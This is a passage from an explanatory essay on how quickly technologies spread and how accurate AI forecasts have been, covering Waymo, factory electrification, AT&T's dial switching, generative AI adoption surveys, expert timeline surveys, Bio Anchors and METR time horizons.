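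One of Waymo's adjustments raises the injury crash rate for human drivers, on the assumption that 32% of their injury crashes never reach police records. Without this adjustment, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.67, which is still 74% lower.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics say the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, because the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Braking probably explains some of the difference. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS announcement, found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. But Waymo also reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had,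 and that difference is harder to explain by braking alone.

The carmakers' forecasts were much further off about how widely driverless cars would be used than about what the cars could do. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, which is roughly one mile in every 14,000.

### Which obstacles apply to office work?

Some of these delays are specific to medicine and driving. A robotaxi company has to buy each car, find somewhere to charge it and get permission to operate in each new city, none of which an accounting program requires. A bookkeeping error can often be corrected the next morning, while a fatal crash or a missed cancer can't. Many office jobs also require no license, though auditing and law do.

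Reliability can also be much easier to prove in an office. Suppose a company will accept one serious error in every 10,000 invoices. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a program would have to process about 30,000 invoices without a serious error to show with 95% confidence that it meets this standard. Software might process that many in a day. But somebody has to check the results, which is hard when nobody knows the right answer or when a mistake only becomes visible years later, as with a badly written contract. One very expensive error can also matter more than thousands of small ones.

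Other obstacles apply to office work almost unchanged. A program that works well on one company's records may do badly on another's, much as the pneumonia network did at other hospitals. If it makes different mistakes from a person, an employee may have to check everything it does. Office jobs also consist of many tasks. And whoever signs a company's accounts is still responsible for them.

Cheaper work may also raise demand, as it did for programmers in COBOL's early decades, but Hinton doubts this will protect every job. He expects AI to replace all call center workers, because people won't call much more often about their bills when the calls are cheaper to answer. His interviewer replied that companies using AI for simple requests, such as password resets, were letting their staff spend longer on the remaining calls. This could preserve some jobs, but only if companies think the longer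 calls are worth paying for.

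## How long do new technologies take to spread?

Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several US cities but account for a tiny share of American driving. A technology's adoption lag, the time between its invention and its use, therefore depends on which users we mean. The first customers may start using it within a few years, and most of the others may start decades later.

### From invention to first use

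Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data from 1820 to 2003 to estimate how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries. The technologies included steamships, railways, telephones, electricity, cars, personal computers and MRI scanners. On average, countries adopted them 45 years after their invention.

Few countries recorded when a technology first arrived, so in a 2008 draft the economists Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew afterward. In their model, use grows fastest just after arrival and then settles down. If growth is slowing more sharply in one country than in another, after allowing for differences in income, the technology probably arrived in the first country more recently. They estimated that steam and motor merchant ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.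 The first US steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the estimated lag was 25 years for the United States and 171 for Nigeria.

For nearly a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data, the method gave an arrival date more than ten years before the technology existed. The draft discards these estimates. Among those it keeps, the median lag is 35 years, well below the average, because some very long waits raise the average.

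Newer technologies arrived much sooner after they were invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later.

Some of this trend could arise because the data end in 2003. A technology invented in 1983, for example, can't show a lag of more than 20 years, even if some countries took longer to adopt it. But in the draft, the trend is almost the same among technologies invented before 1950, for which the cutoff matters less, so it is probably real. It can't continue for long, though, because at that rate a 15-year lag would shrink to nothing within 35 years.

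A later study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, covered 31 technologies in 139 countries. It estimated the average lag at 41 years and found that lags had declined.

None of these averages measures how long a technology takes to become common once it has arrived. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, while falling further behind in how much they used them. ChatGPT was available in much of the world on the day OpenAI launched it, so the 45-year average is of little use for predicting how AI will spread. The time from first use to general use is more relevant, and two well-studied American cases show why it can be long.

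### Electric motors in factories

In 1900, two decades after the light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, according to figures from the economist Paul David quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David used this history to explain why computers had so far done little to raise measured productivity.

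A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how manufacturers moved from this system to motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930. Many manufacturers spent years partway through this change. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes "group drive," in which an electric motor turned a section of shaft for a group of machines, so the machines still had to stand where the shafts were.

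With "unit drive," every machine had its own motor. Managers could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, so workers stopped carrying half-finished parts back and forth. Builders could put the whole factory on one floor and give it a lighter structure, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. A change in one department no longer stopped the others.

An owner with a sound steam-powered factory had little reason to rebuild it. If a new electric factory would save $20,000 a year in running costs but require $30,000 a year in loan payments, the owner does better to keep the old building until it wears out. At that point the owner has to pay for a new building anyway, so the electric design becomes the better choice. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms only after about 1914.

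Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and capital used) in US manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, as we would expect if they shared a cause.

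Besides electricity, David and Wright point to the end of mass immigration from Europe as a common factor. After 1920, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier, so employers had a new reason to use labor carefully. Ford's assembly-line methods spread in the same years. Industries that electrified more tended to get more out of their capital, so electrification probably explains a good part of the 5%, but it doesn't explain all of it.

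### Automatic switching at AT&T

Early telephone callers told an operator whom they wanted, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine that could make these connections. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system, installed its first dial telephones 30 years later, in 1919, and took another 59 years to convert its last local exchange to dial service, in 1978.

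Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, chose AT&T as their case partly because the usual explanations for delay don't apply to it. The company had plenty of capital, made its own equipment, and studied automatic switching almost continuously from 1907.

Part of the early delay was technical. The machines AT&T tried in the early 1900s were no better than operators and saved little money. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers who were having trouble, so AT&T needed other ways to do all of this. In a large city, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but the dial had only numbers. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange. It also had to replace handsets, rewire exchanges, print new directories,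 teach customers to dial, and persuade regulators to accept new prices.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to show why a company in this position may not automate one task at a time. In a simplified version, an activity such as billing involves one task of its own and one it shares with the rest of the business, such as connecting calls. Automating either task saves α/2 per unit. Doing both by the same method, whether by hand or by machine, saves a further β because the two fit together. The third column uses α = 0.2 and β = 0.15.

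| What the company automates | Cost per unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither task | 1 − β | 0.85 |
| One task | 1 − α/2 | 0.90 |
| Both tasks | 1 − α − β | 0.65 |

Automating both tasks cuts the cost by almost a quarter, but automating only one raises it. The company must either pay for all the changes at once or wait until the machines improve.

AT&T had worked out most of these changes by the 1920s, and dial service reached 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross explain the slow finish by the size of local markets. With Q subscribers, the number of possible connections is

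Q(Q − 1) / 2.

A town with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible connections, and a city with 100,000 has about 5 billion. The city has 100 times as many subscribers but 10,000 times as many connections. Large cities therefore had far more to gain from switching calls by machine. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least partly converted, compared with 7% of cities outside the largest 500. The last exchange to convert served Santa Catalina Island, which had about 2,000 residents.

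This explanation doesn't fit every case. Small rural companies that competed with AT&T were among Strowger's first customers because they found it hard to provide operators around the clock. AT&T also had little competition, which could have made it slow to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that Britain automated between 1912 and 1976, and Australia between 1912 and 1991. But the state ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison doesn't show how fast competing companies would have moved.

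When a city did convert, employment changed quickly. The number of operators fell by nearly half, while the number of clerks and mechanics rose, and total telephone employment fell by about 30%.

### The productivity J-curve

Factory owners and AT&T both spent years making changes before they saw the benefits. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that official statistics make such periods look worse than they are. When a company buys a computer, statisticians record an investment. When it spends the same amount on retraining staff and redesigning procedures, they often record only the cost.

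Suppose a company's 100 workers make 100 units a day. For two years, ten of them redesign the company's procedures instead of making units. Output falls to 90 with the same number of workers, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten are producing something valuable. When they return to their old jobs, the new procedures raise output to 120. Measured productivity jumps by a third, and all of it looks like new efficiency, though part of it is the return on the two years of earlier work. On a graph, the error in measured productivity first dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

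Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate this hidden investment. If a company's market value rises by more than it has spent on the assets in its accounts, they treat the difference as the value of assets that the accounts leave out. They estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. The effect was large for software, smaller for hardware, and still small but growing for AI. The estimate is rough because investors can also bid up a share price when they are too optimistic or when a company has little competition.

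People can easily misuse the J-curve to excuse weak productivity. Productivity can be weak for years whether a technology is about to succeed or never will, so weak figures are not evidence of a coming boom.

### How fast is generative AI spreading?

Individuals took up generative AI very quickly. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, a year after its launch, and 800 million in October 2025. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) measured adoption from each technology's first mass-market product. It found that workers had adopted generative AI for their jobs about as fast as they had adopted the personal computer, and that overall use had grown faster than that of either the personal computer or the internet.

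The same researchers survey US adults aged 18 to 64 every quarter. Between August 2024 and May 2026, the share who used generative AI rose from 45% to 62%, and the share of workers who used it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

Most of these people use it for only a little of their work. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used it for work in the previous week, but it assisted with only 6.3% of all work hours and saved the equivalent of 2.2% of all work hours. If users work the same hours as everyone else, each saves a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. That figure may be too high, because workers estimated the savings themselves. In METR's first trial, programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

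The St. Louis Fed calls the adoption of AI at work widespread but shallow. In over 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI on the job. But of the particular tasks in the survey, such as preparing research reports, fewer than 3% were tasks for which most of the people doing them used AI.

The figures for companies are lower. In the US Census Bureau's survey, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. These figures can be lower than the 45% for workers because the survey counts a corner shop and a multinational as one firm each. For example, nine shops could have five employees each and one large company 955. If only the large company uses AI, 10% of firms use it, but over 95% of workers have an employer that does. Some employees also use AI on their own initiative, perhaps without their employer's knowledge.

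Large companies are further along than smaller ones in using agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. But "scaling" can mean use in a single department. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that across all 1,719 respondents, 12% had scaled agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing. McKinsey also sells advice on AI, and managers who answer a survey about AI may be more interested in it than most.

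### Why use by individuals runs ahead of change in companies

A person can start using a chatbot in an afternoon without anyone else changing anything. Suppose an insurance clerk uses one to write letters in ten minutes instead of thirty. The clerk saves time on every claim, but if the claim then waits eight days for an inspector and two for a manager's signature, the customer gets paid hardly any sooner. To pay claims faster, the insurer would have to decide which claims can skip the inspection, who is liable if one turns out to be fraudulent, and what the inspectors should do instead. AT&T had to make similar kinds of changes, and a clerk can't make them alone.

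Some employers also hold adoption back deliberately. Researchers who scored jobs by how much AI could help predicted that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use it, but only 16.8% do. The St. Louis Fed suggests that privacy rules and the consequences of errors explain such gaps. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared the United States with Europe and found that adoption was closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage the use of AI.

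Individual use may still lead to larger changes. People who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, probably because they have learned where it helps. If so, the number of hours it assists should keep rising even without new users.

### Drawing an S-curve through the Census figures

The share of users of a new technology often follows an S-curve, which is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the last users join. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

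p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where p is the share of users at time t, m is the date when the share reaches half, and k sets the speed. It is easier to work with ln(p / (1 − p)), because on this scale the curve becomes a straight line that rises by k every year.

The Census figures give −1.52 for 18% and −1.27 for 22%. That is a rise of 0.25 in eight months, so k is about 0.376 a year. A share of 90% corresponds to ln 9, or about 2.20. The time from July 2026 to 90% is therefore

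(2.20 + 1.27) / 0.376 ≈ 9.2 years,

which gives the autumn of 2035. The curve passes 50% in late 2029.

By the same calculation, k was about 0.13 for electricity's share of factory power in the 1920s and about 0.12 for dial telephones at AT&T in the 1930s. AI is spreading among firms about three times as fast. But the electricity figure measures how much of factories' power was electric, whereas a firm may count as an AI user if one employee drafts emails with it.

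The evidence for 2035 is too weak to treat it as a forecast. A logistic curve with two adjustable numbers fits any two rising points perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that adoption will follow this shape. If each share is wrong by just half a percentage point, the wait for 90% could be anything from about 7 to 12 years. The formula also assumes that every firm will eventually use AI, but if 40% never find a use for it, the share will never reach 90%.

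### Will AI spread like earlier technologies?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. They distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, developing useful products, adopting those products, and the slower work of changing organizations and laws so that people can benefit from them. A higher benchmark score shows progress in methods, but the later stages can still take as long as before.

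In their view, people and institutions can adapt only so fast, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in radiology and driving. They gave little weight to counts of users, because many users relied on AI for very little of their work. The later survey figures support this. The number of users grew rapidly for almost two years, but the share of work hours saved rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

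AI may spread faster than electricity did because software needs no new factories. Much of the delay in electrification came from owners waiting for old buildings to wear out, while a company can start using a new AI model on the computers it already has. Companies can move fast when little else has to change. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI took over most of the coding in less than a year.

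But many of AT&T's obstacles, such as billing, telephone numbers and customers' habits, weren't physical either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a larger J-curve effect for software than for hardware, so companies evidently spend a lot on reorganizing even when the product is easy to install. The lack of factories is a good reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, but it doesn't mean AI will spread immediately.

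The more serious reply is that capable AI could do the reorganizing. It could write the software that connects old systems, redraft procedures and train the staff. It might also make much of the reorganizing unnecessary. In 1900, a machine that understood callers' speech, wrote billing tickets and handled wrong numbers could have taken over the telephone operator's whole job, and AT&T would not have needed dials, new directories or lessons for its customers. Strowger's switch did only one of the operator's tasks, so AT&T had to rearrange everything connected with it.

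Human-level AI would be much more like the imaginary machine than Strowger's switch. No earlier technology could do the full range of intellectual work, so past adoption lags may be a poor guide to how fast human-level AI would spread. They are a better guide to the AI of 2026, which people mostly use for parts of their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the next several years but wrong about what happens after human-level AI arrives.

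Even then, some of the delay would come from outside the company. AT&T needed regulators to approve its prices, and its executives had to answer to Congress for the operators' lost jobs. An AI system could prepare a company's application to a regulator in minutes, but the regulator would still decide when to respond.

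## Have forecasts made since 2015 been too early or too late?

Nobody can yet show that a forecast of human-level AI was too late, but narrower forecasts can prove too early or too late. Since 2015, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do at language, programming and mathematics. Forecasts about games and robots were more often too early, as were some of the boldest claims by company leaders.

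An early example of a forecast that was much too late comes from the board game Go. In 1997 the New York Times quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who thought a computer might need a hundred years or longer to beat people at Go. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

### What AI researchers expected

Less than two months after that match, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues began asking machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They got replies from 352 people, 21% of those they contacted. Grace repeated the questions in 2022 with a mostly new group. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander compared the median answers from both surveys with what had happened, sometimes having to judge whether a milestone had been reached (*Through a Glass Darkly*). The table shows eight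 of the milestones.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Year it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write Python code for a standard sorting method | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
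| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander counted six of the 2016 dates as too early and six as too late, and found the accuracy astonishing. But some of that accuracy depends on how one combines the answers. For the history essay, he used the median answer, 2023, which was exactly right. Grace and colleagues averaged the researchers' probability curves and got 2026, which was three years too late.

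The errors also differed by field, despite the even split. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, points out that games and robotics advanced more slowly than the researchers expected, while language and programming advanced faster.

The 2022 answers look much worse, since nine milestones arrived before the predicted date and none after it, but Alexander's check could not have shown any forecast to be too early. He made it in 2023, and the earliest of the 2022 median dates was 2024, so none of the predicted dates had passed.

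The size of the surprise is stronger evidence against the researchers' forecasts. They had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of happening so soon, and a well-calibrated group should expect about three such surprises at most among 32 milestones. Some of the nine, including the poker milestone, had happened before the survey. ChatGPT reached five others three months after the survey, although the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

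The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and in 2022 the median forecast was 2037. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in December 2024, researchers expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, and by October it claimed to have solved hundreds of other open problems.

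Mathematicians may need several years to validate the prize solution. If it holds, the 2054 forecast was 28 years too late, and the solution came less than two years after that forecast was made. Simon's forecast of an important new theorem by 1967 would then have been 59 years too early.

Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave it an 81% chance, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

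The surveys also asked about human-level AI in two ways. The table gives the dates by which the researchers as a group saw a 50% chance of it.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 18 years earlier in two and a half years. That revision doesn't show that the earlier forecasts were too late, and researchers may have overreacted to ChatGPT. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for AI doing every task moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 individual tasks moved by only one year on average. Researchers already expected most of those tasks to be done soon, so the dates had less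 room to move, but this still suggests that their general outlook changed more than their view of particular problems.

The latest survey may also miss some of the best-informed people. Only 10% of those invited replied. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less where the organizers looked for names.

### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

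In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. They told both groups to consider "feasibility, not adoption," so the slow spread of new technology can't explain the difference between the two groups' answers.

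An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast date for machines doing every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it was 69 years later.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate may well give a later date for all occupations.

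A smaller change in wording also made a large difference. Half of the researchers named the years by which the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. These are two ways of describing the same beliefs, but the first group's 50% date for every task was 17 years away and the second group's was 34.

Alexander's explanation is that most researchers had no settled view and made one up when asked. Someone who works on robot arms may never have considered when machines will do everything. Surveys on other subjects have the same problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites a survey on existential risk in which different wording changed the estimated probability by a factor of 750,000.

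Quoting 2047 alone as what AI researchers expect is therefore misleading. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions and giving a range, in this case a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The choice of question will matter even more when someone scores the survey. If machines can first do every task in 2040, the 2047 forecast will be seven years too late and the forecast from the other question will be 76 years too late.

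### Tournaments and expert panels

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy on questions that can be checked within a few years, so forecasters have more reason to think before answering. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 questions with known answers. Each forecast gave probabilities for a range of outcomes, and Prieto checked where in that range the real outcome fell. If forecasts are unbiased, the real outcome should fall in the upper half about as often as in the lower half.

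Prieto found no overall bias across all the questions. But AI did better on benchmarks than the forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew less than they expected. The computing result is weak evidence about AI, because the question was about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Forecasts of economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, were slightly too high, though this could be chance.

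Some forecasts of benchmark scores were far too low. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted scores for June 2022. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, they expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. On MATH, which has problems from high school competitions, they expected a rise from 7% to about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

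Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH. In 2022 he made two new forecasts for July 2023, and according to Planned Obsolescence, both results fell near the middle of his ranges. Two forecasts by one person are weak evidence that forecasters can stop underestimating progress once they notice the mistake.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the two groups had done about equally well overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. A likely reason is that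 superforecasters rely heavily on past rates of change, which usually works well but makes their dates too late when progress speeds up.

Both groups also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, and $180 million is less than 0.2% of that.

The institute now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd has been a member since August 2025. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are benchmarks of difficult mathematics and programming, respectively.

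| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most of the panel | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, 2026 | Experts: 14% | At least 33% |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | About 3 hours by April 2026 |
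| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The median expert did not expect AI to score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The two figures may differ because the benchmark's problems change over time, which also makes any single score a rough measure of progress.

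Superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than experts and the public do. Their median forecast for when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

### How "biological anchors" reached the 2050s

Some forecasters build a model instead of asking people for dates. Cotra published the best-known one in 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how it worked.

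1. Cotra started from the computation that had gone into the most advanced AI of the time. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ arithmetic operations.
2. She made several guesses about how much computation human-level AI would take, using biology as a guide. For example, it might need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. She gave each guess a weight.
3. She projected how fast developers' effective computation would grow. This depends on how much companies spend, how cheap computing gets, and how much better the algorithms become at using it.
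4. She worked out when the supply would meet the requirement, which gave a median in the 2050s.

The last step is Moravec's 1988 calculation, except that the growth rate now includes improvements in algorithms as well as hardware.

Cotra forecast spending and the price of computing well, but algorithms improved much faster than she assumed. Her main source found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra suspected that progress would be slower on a broad goal than on a narrow benchmark that many researchers were trying to beat, so she lowered the rate to about 30%. Later estimates for the most advanced AI are near 200%, meaning that the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year.

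Cotra had adjusted the figure in the wrong direction. Later research found that algorithms improve much more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements, than on hard ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had also warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times more effective computation, and physical computation keeps growing by its recent factor of 3.6 a year. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, effective computation grows by a factor of 4.68 a year and reaches that level in about 18 years. If they improve by 200% a year, it grows by a factor of 10.8 and takes under 12 years.

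Astral Codex Ten calls Cotra's conclusion twenty years too late, but that compares it with what people now expect rather than with anything that has happened. In 2022, Cotra moved her date to 2040. One of her inputs has proved too low, but that doesn't show that human-level AI will arrive before the 2050s, because her guesses about how much computation it needs could also be wrong.

### AI 2027 and the growth of time horizons

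In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman AI within about three years. The scenario ran slightly ahead of events. Todd cites the forecasters' own assessment that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as they described. At that pace, events would be two to five months behind the scenario after 18 months.

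Revenue grew faster than in *AI 2027*. The scenario gave the leading company revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. However, its most dramatic claims concern 2027 and after. It also describes the single course of events its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later.

Many recent forecasts, including some of LEAP's, rely on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to AI. The AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, roughly along the curve

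p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls. H is the length of task at which AI succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter as long. Both horizons measure human working time, so AI with a horizon of eight hours may finish such a task in minutes.

The 50% horizon was a few seconds in 2020 and almost an hour by 2024. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

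LEAP's experts apparently expected this growth to slow abruptly. When their survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best 80% horizon on record was 1.5 hours. Their forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling in about seven months. But they didn't expect eight hours until 2030, so the next doubling would take well over two years. This comparison is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd dates the first three-hour horizon to April, so some of the panel were forecasting something that had already happened.

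The measure is becoming less useful just as forecasters rely on it more. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure 50% horizons above 16 hours, and the Mythos preview had already reached that length. *Is AI About to “Eat Everything”?* (Newport, 2026) argues that horizons have grown mainly because of specialized coding tools and the software built around AI models, not a general rise in intelligence. That is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of progress in law or management, but a weaker objection to the forecasts, which were about software tasks and were still too low.

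At least one forecast made by extending trends has been about right. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that people who forecast this way had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. An analysis in July had also found AI level with superforecasters, which makes it less likely that the win was luck.

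### What company leaders predicted

In late 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. By then AI could beat most people at competition mathematics, but no system could do everything a capable person can do at a desk. If he meant intelligence in general, his forecast was too early.

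Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That forecast has until the end of 2027 to come true. His forecast about code, made two months later, did not come true by its deadline.

Some bold forecasts have proved more accurate. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. When Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy."

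Todd concludes that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. This fits Amodei's forecast about code, at least at companies that were keen on AI, but not Musk's promises about driverless cars, which were years too early. Todd, however, was judging only the past 18 months of AI progress. His rule may work when leaders describe software that their own staff are about to finish, but fail when the forecast depends on regulators, factories or the public.

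### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

Todd claims more broadly that almost everyone, himself included, expected AI to progress more slowly over those 18 months than it did. The outcomes of three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two came much sooner than he expected.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, when it may be as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% after two years, but someone who expects it to gain two points every six months will predict 10%. Shannon warned about this kind of straight-line thinking in 1963.

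Todd's evidence is good for the questions he considers, but those questions favor his conclusion. Most concern mathematics, programming or the revenue of AI companies, where progress was unusually fast, and none concern household robots or driverless cars. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or output in the wider economy by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't.

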